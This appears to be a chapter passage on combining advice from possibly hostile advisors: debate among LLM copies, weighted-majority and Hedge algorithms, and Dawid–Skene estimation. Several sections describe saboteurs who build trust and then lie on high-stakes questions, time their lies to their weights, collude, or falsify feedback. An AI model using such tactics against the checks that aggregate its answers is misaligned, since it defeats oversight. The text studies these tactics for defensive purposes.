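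Discussion can do better if members give more weight to good arguments. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses both the urn result and a theorem by Hu and colleagues that gives conditions under which discussion beats a vote. The two are compatible because the urn result assumes that each member's belief matches the average belief of those it hears. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that discussion improves accuracy on average if members tend to state higher confidence when they are right. But a hostile member can falsify its confidence, as in the tests by Lee and colleagues.

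Some of the apparent benefit of discussion comes from each advisor reconsidering its own answer. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on hard arithmetic problems rose from 25.6% to 58.8% when copies of the model discussed their answers, and to 61.0% when each copy reviewed its own work separately. Ministral-3-8B reached 20.7% with discussion and 48.3% with separate review.

Discussion also makes agreement weaker evidence. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral et al., 2026) compared three copies of a model discussing a question with three copies reflecting on it separately for the same number of rounds. Discussion beat the initial majority vote by about one percentage point for two of the three models tested, with no clear gain for the third. But all three copies agreed on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often after discussion than after separate reflection.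 On questions where the copies had initially disagreed, the effective number of advisors fell to between 1.02 and 1.07 after twelve rounds of discussion, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after reflection. Copies that changed their answers after reading the others' had often settled on the new answer before writing any reasoning of their own.

A group's accuracy depends heavily on who joins the discussion. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) had three copies of Llama-3.1-70B discuss hard maths problems, which they finished with 42% accuracy. Replacing one copy with an honest model from another family raised the honest members' average to 71%, while replacing it with a hostile version of that model lowered their average to 22%.

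Replacing one honest Llama copy with a different honest model also helped when another copy was already hostile. Among questions that all the honest members had answered correctly at first, the share where at least one of them ended up wrong fell from 31% to 6%. These comparisons probably overstate how much the new model helped the Llama copies, because its own answers count in the results whenever it is honest.

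An agent can let its advisors discuss a question and still keep their separate votes by recording every answer before the discussion starts. It can then ask anyone who changes sides why they did. The agent can check a reason such as a newly discovered arithmetic error, but "the others disagreed" adds nothing to the votes it already has.

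## Weighting advisors by their track record

An agent that learns the right answer after each question can record which advisors were right. It then doesn't have to assume how many advisors are honest or know their accuracies beforehand, which the weighted votes described earlier required.

Computer scientists call this problem *prediction with expert advice*. In each round, every advisor gives an answer, and the agent chooses one and then learns which answer was right. *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) makes no assumptions about where the questions and answers come from, so its results hold even for the worst possible sequence. *How to Use Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1997) describes the problem as a game against an adversary who controls everything except the agent. The adversary decides what each advisor says and chooses the right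 answer after hearing the agent's prediction.

Against such an adversary, no agent can be sure of being right more than half the time. But an agent can still aim for low regret, which means losing little more in total than the best single advisor. The adversary can then make the agent do badly only by making every advisor do badly too.

### The halving rule

In the simplest case, one advisor is never wrong, but the agent doesn't know which one. Under the *halving rule*, the agent follows the majority of the advisors who have made no mistakes so far.

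Whenever the agent is wrong, at least half of the remaining advisors were wrong too, and the agent dismisses every advisor who was wrong. A pool of 1,000 shrinks to at most 500 after the first mistake, 250 after the second, and 1 after the ninth, when only the perfect advisor remains. With *n* advisors, the agent makes at most log₂ *n* mistakes.

This holds even if the other 999 advisors collude and know all the answers in advance. They can mislead the agent only if many of them give a wrong answer together, and every advisor who does so is removed from the pool.

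The rule fails if every advisor sometimes errs. In the example, there is a 92% chance that none of the seven honest advisors is left after 20 questions.

### Weighted majority

An agent could instead copy whichever advisor has the best record so far. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) notes that this strategy, called *follow the leader*, can have very low regret in easy cases but has no guarantee against an adversary. Twenty colluding advisors can arrange that in each round the current leader is wrong and the other 19 are right. The agent is then wrong every time, although each advisor is wrong only once in 20 rounds.

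Littlestone and Warmuth's *weighted majority* algorithm uses every advisor's record. Each advisor starts with a weight of 1, and the agent follows the side with the greater total weight. It then multiplies the weight of every advisor who was wrong by a fixed factor, such as one half. A mistake reduces an advisor's influence but never removes it.

The proof that this works follows the total weight of the pool, which starts at *n*. Whenever the agent is wrong, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong answer. Halving that part removes at least a quarter of the total. Weights never increase, so after the agent has made *M* mistakes, the total is at most

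n × (3/4)ᴹ.

An advisor who has made *m* mistakes has a weight of (1/2)ᵐ. One advisor's weight cannot exceed the total, so

(1/2)ᵐ ≤ n × (3/4)ᴹ.

Taking logarithms and solving for *M* gives

M ≤ (m + log₂ n) / log₂(4/3) ≈ 2.41(m + log₂ n).

This limit on the agent's mistakes holds relative to every advisor, including the best one. If the best of 1,000 advisors makes 10 mistakes, the agent makes at most 48, however long the sequence is and whatever the other 999 do. Littlestone and Warmuth also show that the limit is lower when several advisors are good. If *k* of them make at most *m* mistakes each, log₂(n/k) replaces log₂ n in the limit. If 400 of the 1,000 advisors make at most 10 mistakes each, the limit falls from 48 to 27.

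### Six rounds by hand

The table shows four advisors over six rounds. Anna, Ben and Carla are honest, and Dan is hostile and always gives the wrong answer. Each weight is the advisor's weight at the start of that round.

| Round | Anna | Ben | Carla | Dan | Who is wrong | Weight on the right answer | Weight on the wrong answer | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Anna, Ben, Dan | 1 | 3 | Wrong |
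| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | Dan | 2 | 0.5 | Right |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 | Anna, Dan | 1.5 | 0.75 | Right |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/8 | Anna, Ben, Dan | 1 | 0.875 | Right |
| 5 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/16 | Carla, Dan | 0.375 | 1.0625 | Wrong |
| 6 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/32 | Dan | 0.875 | 0.031 | Right |

In round 4, the agent correctly sides with Carla against the other three, while a simple majority vote would have given the wrong answer. In round 5, Carla makes her only mistake, and the agent follows her because her good record gives her more weight than Anna and Ben combined. After six rounds, Dan's weight is 1/64, so his vote hardly matters.

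The agent makes two mistakes and Carla makes one. The formula allows up to seven mistakes, more than the number of rounds, so it guarantees nothing over such a short run.

### Choosing an advisor at random

The factor of 2.41 is a serious weakness when even the best advisor often errs. If the best of seven advisors is wrong on 200 of 1,000 questions, the formula allows the agent up to 488 mistakes, hardly better than tossing a coin. Smaller cuts to the weights bring the factor closer to 2, but *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) shows that no deterministic rule can guarantee a factor below 2. Suppose one advisor always says "safe" and another always says "unsafe". An adversary who can predict the agent's choice can make it wrong every time. Exactly one advisor is wrong in each round, so the better of the two errs at most half as often as the agent.

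The agent can avoid this by picking one advisor at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and following that advisor. The adversary may know the weights but must decide which answer is right without knowing which advisor the agent will pick.

Freund and Schapire (1995), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, developed this idea into an algorithm called *Hedge*. They introduce it with a gambler who keeps losing at the races and lets his friends bet for him, dividing each stake according to how well they have done. An agent that can divide its stake in this way doesn't need to choose at random. Hedge also covers mistakes of different sizes. Each advisor has a loss between 0 and 1 in every round, and the agent multiplies the advisor's weight by

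e^(−η × loss),

where η, the *learning rate*, determines how strongly the agent reacts to each loss. With the best learning rate for *T* rounds, the expected regret is at most

√((T/2) ln n).

With 20 advisors and 10,000 rounds, the agent expects to make at most about 122 more mistakes than the best advisor, or 1.2 per hundred rounds. Over a million rounds, the limit is about 1,224, or 0.12 per hundred. Adding 980 hostile advisors to the original 20 raises the limit for 10,000 rounds only from 122 to 186.

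The proof again compares the total weight with the weight of the best advisor. In each round, the total shrinks by a factor equal to the average of e^(−η × loss) over the advisors, weighted by their chances of being picked. By an inequality due to the statistician Wassily Hoeffding, this factor is at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8), where ℓ is the agent's expected loss in that round. If the agent's expected losses add up to *L*, the final total weight is at most

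n × e^(−ηL + η²T/8).

The best advisor, with a total loss of L*, has a weight of e^(−ηL*), which cannot exceed the total. Taking logarithms gives

L − L* ≤ (ln n)/η + ηT/8.

The first term is large if the agent learns too slowly, and the second is large if it overreacts to chance errors. The two terms are equal when η is √(8 ln n / T), the value that *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) gives for this bound. In the example with 20 advisors, η is about 0.049, so each mistake reduces an advisor's weight by less than 5%, and each term is about 61.

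No algorithm can guarantee a much smaller gap to the best advisor than Hedge does. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, explains this with losses decided by coin tosses. Any algorithm then expects to lose half the time, but the luckiest of the *n* advisors loses less often. For large *n* and *T*, the gap is about √((T/2) ln n), the same as Hedge's limit.

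An agent that doesn't know how many rounds there will be can lower its learning rate over time. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* gives a regret limit of √(T ln n) for this method, or 173 in the example. The limit can be much lower if the best advisor makes few mistakes. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues have a related algorithm for an agent that knows the best advisor's total loss in advance. If the best of 20 advisors makes 100 mistakes, the agent's regret is at most 19.5.

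Freund and Schapire also let the agent start with unequal weights. If it gives one trusted advisor half the starting weight and splits the rest equally among the other 19, its regret relative to the trusted advisor is at most 75 instead of 122. The limit relative to any of the others rises to 136.

Choosing advisors at random improves the worst case but can lead to more mistakes in other cases. The agent in the table made two mistakes, but it would have made 2.5 on average if it had picked advisors at random using the same weights.

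### What low regret leaves out

An agent with low regret does nearly as well as its best advisor, but that advisor may be poor. If the best of 20 advisors is wrong on 4,000 of 10,000 questions, Hedge may be wrong on 4,122.

The best single advisor can also be much worse than the whole pool. With seven honest, independent advisors who are each right 80% of the time, an agent that picks one at random is also right 80% of the time, whatever the weights, while a simple majority is right 96.7% of the time. The agent can fix this by treating the majority vote as an eighth advisor, since any procedure that gives an answer can be an advisor. Littlestone and Warmuth similarly combine several versions of one learning algorithm with different settings. Over 10,000 rounds, the eighth advisor raises the limit on regret only from 99 to 102. The agent then expects at most about 435 mistakes, compared with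 2,000 if it follows single advisors. It can also add an advisor that always says "unsafe", so that its total loss is never much higher than if it had not acted at all.

Agents that face irreversible harm need a guarantee other than a limit on regret, because regret measures total loss and can be low even after a disaster. An agent that makes just one more mistake than its best advisor has a regret of 1, even if that mistake was to approve the action that destroyed it. Hedge requires losses between 0 and 1, so if a ruinous mistake is 1,000 times as bad as an ordinary one, the ruinous mistake counts as 1 and the ordinary one as 0.001. A regret of 122 then allows 122 more ruinous mistakes than the best advisor makes. Being wrong on 10,000 ordinary questions would add only 10 to the total loss, so the limit isn't a useful check on ordinary mistakes either.

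The comparison with the best advisor also takes the sequence of questions as given. Freund and Schapire apply Hedge to repeated games such as rock, paper, scissors, where the agent does nearly as well as the best advisor would have done against the moves the opponent actually made, though the opponent might have played differently against that advisor. Similarly, an agent that takes bad advice and breaks a machine may spend the next hundred rounds on questions about repairs. Its regret is measured against the best advisor's answers to those questions, even if that advisor would have kept the machine from breaking.

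Finally, basic Hedge requires the agent to learn every advisor's loss after every round. Seldin contrasts an investor, who can see how all the stocks performed, with a doctor, who sees only the result of the treatment the patient received. If the agent declines an action and never learns whether it was safe, it cannot use basic Hedge to update the advisors' weights after that round. False feedback would lead the agent to give more weight to the wrong advisors.

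The guarantee holds even against advisors who plan around the algorithm, but it limits only the total error. The saboteur described earlier, who lies only about serious questions, may well be the best advisor by this measure.

### When the best advisor changes

An advisor can be reliable for years and then become careless, or an attacker can take control of it. Suppose that when this happens to the best advisor, it has made 500 fewer mistakes than the second-best, and the agent halves an advisor's weight after each mistake. If the former best advisor is now always wrong and the other always right, their weights will take 500 rounds to become equal.

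Littlestone and Warmuth's remedy is to stop reducing a weight once it is small enough. For example, the agent can leave an advisor's weight alone if it is no more than a tenth of the pool's average. If a different advisor is best in each period, the agent's mistakes in a period are then at most

3.11(m + log₂ n + 4.3),

where *m* is the number of mistakes that period's best advisor makes. With seven advisors, each change costs the agent at most about 22 mistakes, plus about three for every mistake by the new best advisor. The agent doesn't have to know when the changes happen or how many there will be.

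*Tracking the Best Expert* (Herbster and Warmuth, 1998) introduced a more widely used method called *Fixed Share*. After the usual update, the agent takes a small fraction α of each advisor's weight and divides the total equally among all advisors. If α is 0, the weights depend on the whole record as before, and if α is 1, the agent always weights everyone equally (*Universal Codes from Switching Strategies*, 2013).

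With 20 advisors and an α of 0.1%, no advisor's share of the total weight falls below one in 20,000. If the agent halves weights at each error, any advisor with the minimum share, even a saboteur with a terrible record, can regain half of the total after about 14 rounds in which it is right and everyone else is wrong.

Fixed Share has low regret relative to the best *sequence* of advisors, such as Anna for the first 3,000 rounds and Carla for the rest. With 20 advisors, 10,000 rounds and up to five changes, there are about 4 × 10²⁵ such sequences. An agent could in principle treat each sequence as a separate advisor and run Hedge on all of them, with a regret of at most about 543. *Score-based change point detection via tracking the best of infinitely many experts* (2024) explains that Fixed Share is equivalent to running Hedge on all possible sequences with particular starting weights. With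 Fixed Share, the agent stores only one weight per advisor, so it needs 20 weights instead of 4 × 10²⁵.

The limit is 543 instead of 122 because the agent is compared with the best sequence with five changes, which can be far better than any single advisor. The agent also has to choose α, which should be larger if changes are frequent. *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2015) describes a later method that doesn't require this choice, and its regret grows only slightly faster with the number of rounds.

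### Advisors who are sometimes silent

Many advisors speak only about what they know. An engineer who specialises in bridges may have nothing to say about tunnels, and it would be unfair to count that silence as a mistake. In *Using and combining predictors that specialize*, Freund, Schapire and colleagues call such advisors *specialists*, who are "awake" when they give an answer and "asleep" otherwise. One of their examples is a program that sorts news articles by topic, treating each of about 100,000 words as a specialist that is awake only when the word appears in the article.

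The agent treats the awake advisors as the whole pool. It combines their answers and updates their weights in the usual way, then rescales these weights to keep their sum the same as before the round. It leaves the other weights unchanged.

For example, suppose three advisors have weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the third is silent. If the first is wrong and the second is right, the agent halves the first advisor's weight, which leaves both at 1/4. It then raises each to 3/8 to restore their original total of 3/4. The silent advisor keeps its 1/4, and now has less weight than the advisor who was right.

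*Sleeping Experts*, a set of lecture slides from Royal Holloway, University of London, suggests imagining that silent advisors follow those who speak. They then do exactly as well as the group, so they neither gain nor lose by staying silent.

The best single advisor is no longer a sensible standard, because every advisor may leave some questions unanswered. Freund and colleagues instead compare the agent with the best fixed mixture of advisors, such as one that gives equal weight to the bridge engineer and a tunnel engineer and listens to whichever of them answers. The guarantee is weaker when the advisors who answer in each round carry less of the mixture's weight.

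They work this out for advisors who state probabilities, where the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. Suppose a pool of 20 advisors includes the two engineers, and exactly one of the two is awake in each round. If all advisors start with equal weights, the agent's total loss exceeds that of the mixture by at most 4.6, however many rounds there are. An agent would lose the same amount by giving the right answer a probability of 1% on one question.

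## Strategic advisors and falsified feedback

An advisor's good record protects the agent only if the advisor keeps behaving the same way. Suppose an agent uses Hedge with two advisors to answer 10,000 questions. One is honest and right 80% of the time. The other is a saboteur who knows every answer, tells the truth on the first 6,400 questions and lies on the rest. When the lies begin, the honest advisor has made about 1,280 mistakes and the saboteur none, so the agent follows the saboteur almost every time. It continues to do so for about 1,600 lies, until both advisors have made the same number of mistakes, and then switches to the honest one.

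Hedge's guarantee holds throughout. The agent makes about 2,000 mistakes in total, the same as the honest advisor, because it makes almost none on the first 6,400 questions. The lies cause only as many extra mistakes as the truthful answers had prevented. But if the early questions are trivial and the later ones grave, the agent is much worse off, because it has avoided trivial mistakes and made grave ones instead.

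Regret is calculated with the questions and every advisor's answers held fixed. The saboteur's lies are therefore treated as if it would have told them anyway, even though it may have started lying because the agent had come to trust it.

### Timing lies to the weights

*Malicious Experts versus the Multiplicative Weights Algorithm in Online Prediction* (Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang, 2020) studies an agent with two advisors, one honest and one a saboteur. The agent divides its stake between them in proportion to their weights and loses whatever share is on the wrong answer. After each mistake an advisor makes, the agent cuts that advisor's weight by a fixed factor. The honest advisor is right with probability μ. The saboteur knows the correct answer and everything that has happened so far, but not what the honest advisor is about to say.

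An agent that followed only the honest advisor would lose 1 − μ per question on average. Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert*, had shown that a saboteur who must plan all its answers in advance can do hardly any better than by lying every time. Its weight then soon approaches zero, and the average loss settles at 1 − μ. Bayraktar and colleagues proved that a saboteur who can react to the weights can keep the average loss above 1 − μ indefinitely, though not above 1 − μ². When μ is 0.8, both advisors start with equal weights, and the agent halves an advisor's weight after each mistake, the highest average loss the saboteur can force is between 0.227 and 0.36, compared with 0.2 for following only the honest advisor.

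The lower figure comes from a simple strategy, in which the saboteur lies when it has half the weight and tells the truth when it has a third.

| Saboteur's share of the weight | Saboteur's answer | Honest advisor | Agent's loss | Saboteur's next share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Lie | Right (80%) | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | Lie | Wrong (20%) | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1/3 | Truth | Right (80%) | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1/3 | Truth | Wrong (20%) | 2/3 | 1/2 |

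In the long run, the saboteur has half the weight on 20% of questions, where the agent loses 0.6 on average, and a third of the weight on the other 80%, where the agent loses 0.133. The agent's overall average loss is 0.227. The saboteur lies on only 20% of questions, so its record is exactly as good as the honest advisor's. It does extra damage by lying only when its weight is high.

In this example, 0.227 is also the most that any strategy can achieve in the long run. A lie that lowers the saboteur's share from 1/2 to 1/3 adds 1/2 to the agent's loss. To regain that share, the saboteur must tell the truth on a question that the honest advisor gets wrong, which reduces the loss by 1/3. The saboteur gains 1/6 from each cycle, and a cycle takes 6.25 questions on average. Halving a weight never changes the saboteur's share by more than 1/6, so no other cycle gains more.

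The saboteur gains less from each cycle when the cuts to the weights are smaller. Bayraktar and colleagues therefore lower the learning rate over time, setting it to √(8 ln 2 / *t*) on question *t*. A standard regret bound then limits the agent's loss to at most about 118 more than the honest advisor's over 10,000 questions, and the average excess per question approaches zero as the number of questions grows. The saboteur cannot get around this bound because it cannot make the honest advisor less accurate.

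The bound for a falling learning rate applies to an agent that recalculates every weight from the whole record at the current rate. The formula that Bayraktar and colleagues print instead multiplies the old weights by ever smaller penalties, so early mistakes count for more than late ones. With that formula, the saboteur who starts lying after 6,400 questions keeps nearly all the weight almost to the end, and the agent's average loss is about 0.36 despite the falling rate.

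### Zero regret and a missed opportunity

An agent can also reverse an advisor's answers instead of following or ignoring them. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, a 2026 paper on training AI systems from several experts' preferences, describes a method that does this by giving negative trust to consistently adversarial experts. An advisor that knows the agent may reverse its answers can exploit the agent's memory.

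A game in Hartline's *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) illustrates how. In terms of advice, the agent can follow an advisor, ignore it or do the opposite. Following gains 0.1 if the advice is helpful and loses 1 if it is misleading. Doing the opposite loses 1 if the advice is helpful and gains 1 if it is misleading. Ignoring it gives 0. The advisor is helpful for 500 rounds and misleading for the next 500. An agent that always picks the option with the highest total so far follows the advisor for about 550 rounds and then ignores it. Doing the opposite would now gain 1 every round, but that option's total fell so low during the helpful period that it gets back to 0 only at the end. The agent finishes with about 0, and no single option would have done better over the 1,000 rounds. Its regret is therefore zero, even though it passed up a gain of about 450.

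Hedge has this weakness too. The remedy is low *swap regret*, meaning that on the rounds when the agent chose a given option, no other single option would have done much better. Such an agent separately tracks the rounds in which it ignored the advisor, and soon learns from them that it should do the opposite. Hartline proves that a manipulator facing such an agent gains no lasting advantage over committing to its best fixed strategy, although this protection can take a long time to work. It can also fail when several agents face the same manipulator. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) gives an example in which a third party that wants two agents to disagree can manipulate them jointly, even though both have low swap regret.

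### Policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) proposed *policy regret* in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*. It is the agent's total loss minus what it would have lost by following the best single advisor from the start, given how everyone else would have reacted to that choice.

Ordinary regret and policy regret can differ greatly. Suppose an adversary controls seven advisors and remembers which one the agent follows first. If the agent follows Anna first, all seven are wrong on every later question. Otherwise, they are all right. Ordinary regret is zero in both cases, because the advisors are equally good in every round. Policy regret after choosing Anna is nearly equal to the number of questions. No algorithm can avoid this, because the adversary can attach the penalty to the advisor the agent is most likely to choose first, who is chosen with probability at least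 one in seven. Arora and colleagues point out that an algorithm could achieve low ordinary regret by provoking an adversary into making every alternative look equally bad.

A guarantee is possible if the adversary reacts only to the agent's last *m* choices. The agent divides the questions into blocks, follows one advisor throughout each block and updates its weights only at the end. After the first *m* questions of a block, the adversary reacts as if the agent had followed that advisor from the start, so the block's average loss is a fair measure of the advisor. Policy regret then grows in proportion to T^(2/3) for *T* questions, compared with √T for ordinary regret. With seven advisors and a memory of ten questions, the formulas of Arora and colleagues give at most about 19 extra mistakes per hundred questions over a million questions, and about 2 per hundred over a billion.

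Most agents will never ask that many questions, and a saboteur may react to choices made long ago. In *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) object to short memory windows because an early choice can influence an opponent long after that choice has left the window. Their own measure compares the agent with strategies that change over time and react to the opponent. In the worst case, regret by this measure also grows in proportion to the number of rounds. To get slower growth, they assume, among other things, that opponents respond similarly to similar histories. A saboteur who turns hostile only after one particular event may not meet this condition.

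Liu and colleagues also show that reacting to an opponent can help both players. In their version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players who minimise ordinary regret end up betraying each other and earn 0.2 each per round. If both instead start by cooperating and then copy the other's last move, they earn 0.6 each, although their ordinary regret is high.

### Falsified feedback

All these methods assume that the agent sees the true results. If someone falsifies those results, the agent may distrust its best advisor even when every advisor is honest. *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (Amir, Attias and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a recommendation system that should serve genuine users but learns partly from malicious users' reactions.

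In their model, each advisor has a fixed average loss, and Δ is the gap between the best advisor and the second-best. An adversary may change the losses that the agent sees. The *corruption budget* C is the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change to any advisor's loss in that round, so reversing the reported answer on 100 questions uses a budget of 100. Amir and colleagues proved that the agent's regret, measured by the true losses, is at most on the order of

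(ln n)/Δ + C,

however many rounds there are.

The proof is short if the agent knows Δ. It starts from a bound on Hedge's regret as measured by the *reported* losses. That regret is at most (ln n)/η plus η times a sum of squared differences between the chosen advisors' losses and the best advisor's. Each squared difference is at most 1, and it is zero when the agent follows the best advisor. Following anyone else costs at least Δ in true regret on average, so if R is the expected true regret, the sum is at most R/Δ. Falsification can separate true regret from reported regret by at most 2C. Together these give

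R ≤ (ln n)/η + 2C + (η/Δ)R.

Setting η to Δ/2 makes the last term R/2, and moving it to the left gives R ≤ 4(ln n)/Δ + 4C. If the best of seven advisors is right 90% of the time and the next best 80%, the bound on R is about 78 without falsification and 478 with a falsification budget of 100.

An agent that knows neither Δ nor C can get a bound of the same order by using a falling learning rate and recalculating its weights from the whole record. Amir and colleagues showed that the version with ever smaller penalties can have regret on the order of C/Δ, which is ten times C in this example.

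No algorithm can avoid the dependence on C. Suppose one of two advisors is always right and the other always wrong, and the adversary falsifies the feedback so that both look perfect for the first C rounds. The agent can't tell them apart during those rounds, so its expected loss is C/2.

The bound is useful only if falsification is rare compared with the gap in accuracy between advisors. Suppose two advisors err independently and are right 90% and 80% of the time. If an attacker reverses the answer reported as correct on 5% of questions, all of them ones that only the better advisor got right, both advisors appear to be right 85% of the time. With slightly more falsification, the worse advisor looks better for as long as the attack continues.

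The guarantee changes if the attacker corrupts the advice but not the feedback. Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, measures regret by the losses after corruption, which suits this case, and replaces C in the bound with √(C(ln n)/Δ). With seven advisors, a gap of 0.1 and a budget of 100, and ignoring constants, the bound falls from about 119 to 64. Part of this improvement comes from an easier comparison, because the best advisor's corrupted answers now count against it too.

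### Limiting what saved-up trust can buy

A cap on weights limits how much influence any one advisor can gain from a good record. Suppose the agent caps the weight of the earlier saboteur, who lies only about grave questions, at just under two honest votes. The pool of seven is then exactly as accurate as a simple majority vote. Compared with full weighting, the agent makes fewer errors on grave questions but more on ordinary ones.

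Colluding saboteurs can get around individual caps if some tell the truth to gain weight while others lie. *Beating the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm* (Aggarwal, Castellanos Joo and Gupta, 2017) simulates an adversary who controls 100 of 1,000 advisors in this way, while the rest guess at random. The saboteurs' combined weight rose for about 11 rounds before falling.

The agent can also keep separate weights for each type of question, so that an advisor can't gain weight on serious questions by answering trivial ones correctly. The agent then has to recognise the type before it decides, and it learns more slowly because it has a shorter record of each advisor's answers for each type. With seven advisors and 10,000 questions divided equally among ten types, Hedge's regret bound rises from 99 to 312. Separate weights also don't protect the agent from the first lie about a serious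 question, because the saboteur still has its starting weight at that point.

A less drastic option is to count each answer in proportion to what was at stake. Suppose the 6,400 truthful answers in the opening example concerned matters a hundredth as important as the later ones. At the learning rate that Bayraktar and colleagues use, the saboteur would then have about 59% of the weight at the first high-stakes question, instead of nearly all of it.

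*Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems* (2008) describes the *influence limiter*, which ties raters' influence to their past contributions. Informative raters can gain influence over time, but the algorithm limits the net damage an attacker can do, whatever ratings the attacker gives. An attacker can still do serious damage to one recommendation after improving many others. *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) gives users who pool their experience a related guarantee that adding malicious users does very little damage.

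Some advisors distort their answers only to be chosen. Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, designed the first low-regret method under which such advisors do best by answering honestly, even if they plan far ahead. For every past question, the agent picks one advisor at random and gives it a penalty point with a probability that rises with its loss on that question. The agent then follows the advisor with the fewest points, and redraws all the points before the next choice. An advisor minimises its expected loss by reporting its true probabilities, so honesty also gives it the best chance of selection. This assumes that the advisor regards the questions as independent. Over T questions with n advisors, regret grows roughly as √(Tn), compared with √(T ln n) for Hedge. The method doesn't deter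 a saboteur, who can tell the truth to get chosen and start lying once the agent trusts it.

The agent can also let an advisor's responsibilities grow gradually. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) analyses a repeated game in which one side advises the other and either side controls the stakes. When the two sides' interests may conflict sharply, the stakes rise over time in equilibrium. Starting small limits the damage from an early betrayal, but a patient saboteur can wait for the stakes to rise. An agent can guard against this by never risking more on an advisor's word than that advisor's past advice has demonstrably gained it. Under this rule, no record is long enough to justify an irreversible action on one advisor's word, so the agent needs approval from several advisors for such actions.

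## Estimating reliability when the right answers are never seen

An agent that never learns the right answers can still record how often its advisors agree with one another. If their errors are independent, the agent can use these agreement rates to work out how accurate each advisor is.

### What three advisors reveal about one another

Suppose every advisor errs independently and is as accurate about safe actions as about unsafe ones. Two advisors with accuracies p₁ and p₂ agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

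p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Subtracting the share of questions on which they disagree gives a number, c₁₂, that is a product of one factor for each advisor:

c₁₂ = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1).

The factor 2p − 1 is the advisor's *edge* over a coin toss. It is 1 for an advisor who is always right, 0 for one who tosses a coin and −1 for one who is always wrong. When both answers are equally common, c₁₂ is also the correlation between the two advisors' votes.

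Two advisors are not enough, because an agreement rate of 74% fits accuracies of 90% and 80% but also 100% and 74%. A third advisor adds two more agreement rates, which gives three equations for three unknowns. Multiplying c₁₂ by c₁₃ and dividing by c₂₃ cancels the other two advisors' edges and leaves

(2p₁ − 1)² = c₁₂c₁₃ / c₂₃.

Suppose the first advisor agrees with the second on 74% of questions and with the third on 66%, while the second and third agree on 62%. The values of *c* are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The square of the first advisor's edge is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24, or 0.64, so the edge is 0.8 and the accuracy is 90%. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 gives edges of 0.6 and 0.4 for the other two, so their accuracies are 80% and 70%.

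In practice, the agent has to estimate the agreement rates from a limited number of questions. After 1,000 questions, its reliability estimate for the best of these advisors has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, compared with about one point if it could check the answers.

An edge of −0.8 also has a square of 0.64, so the same data fit accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%. If all three advisors reversed all their answers, they would agree as often as before. The agent therefore has to assume something about the pool, usually that most advisors do better than chance. *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* (Kleindessner and Awasthi, 2018) cites a slightly different condition for independent advisors, that their average accuracy is above one half and at least three of them do better or worse than a coin toss.

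### The Dawid–Skene model

Many advisors are better at recognising one answer than another. A cautious inspector, for example, may catch nearly every unsafe action but also reject many safe ones. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a model that allows for this. In it, each question has a true answer that nobody sees, and each advisor has an *error table* that gives the probability of each reply for each true answer. The model also treats the advisors' replies as independent of each other, given the true answer.

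The agent could fill in the error tables if it knew the true answers, and could estimate the true answers if it knew the tables. The *expectation-maximization* algorithm starts with a guess and alternates between these two steps. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, set out the equations. In the expectation step, the probability that the true answer is *t* is proportional to

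(how common *t* is) × (the product of the advisors' table entries for their actual replies if the truth is *t*).

In the maximization step, the agent recalculates each table by counting replies, weighting each question by these probabilities. It also updates its estimate of how common each answer is.

Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla each judge 20 actions, and the agent starts by assuming that the majority is always right. The majority labels ten actions safe and ten unsafe. Of the ten labelled safe, Anna calls nine safe, Ben eight and Carla six. Of the ten labelled unsafe, Anna calls one safe, Ben three and Carla one. These counts are the first error tables, and the last column shows the result of the expectation step that follows.

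| Anna | Ben | Carla | Number of actions | Probability that the action is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Safe | 3 | 99% |
| Unsafe | Safe | Safe | 1 | 64% |
| Safe | Unsafe | Safe | 2 | 94% |
| Safe | Safe | Unsafe | 4 | 91% |
| Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe | 1 | 53% |
| Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe | 3 | 12% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe | 1 | 16% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | 5 | 1% |

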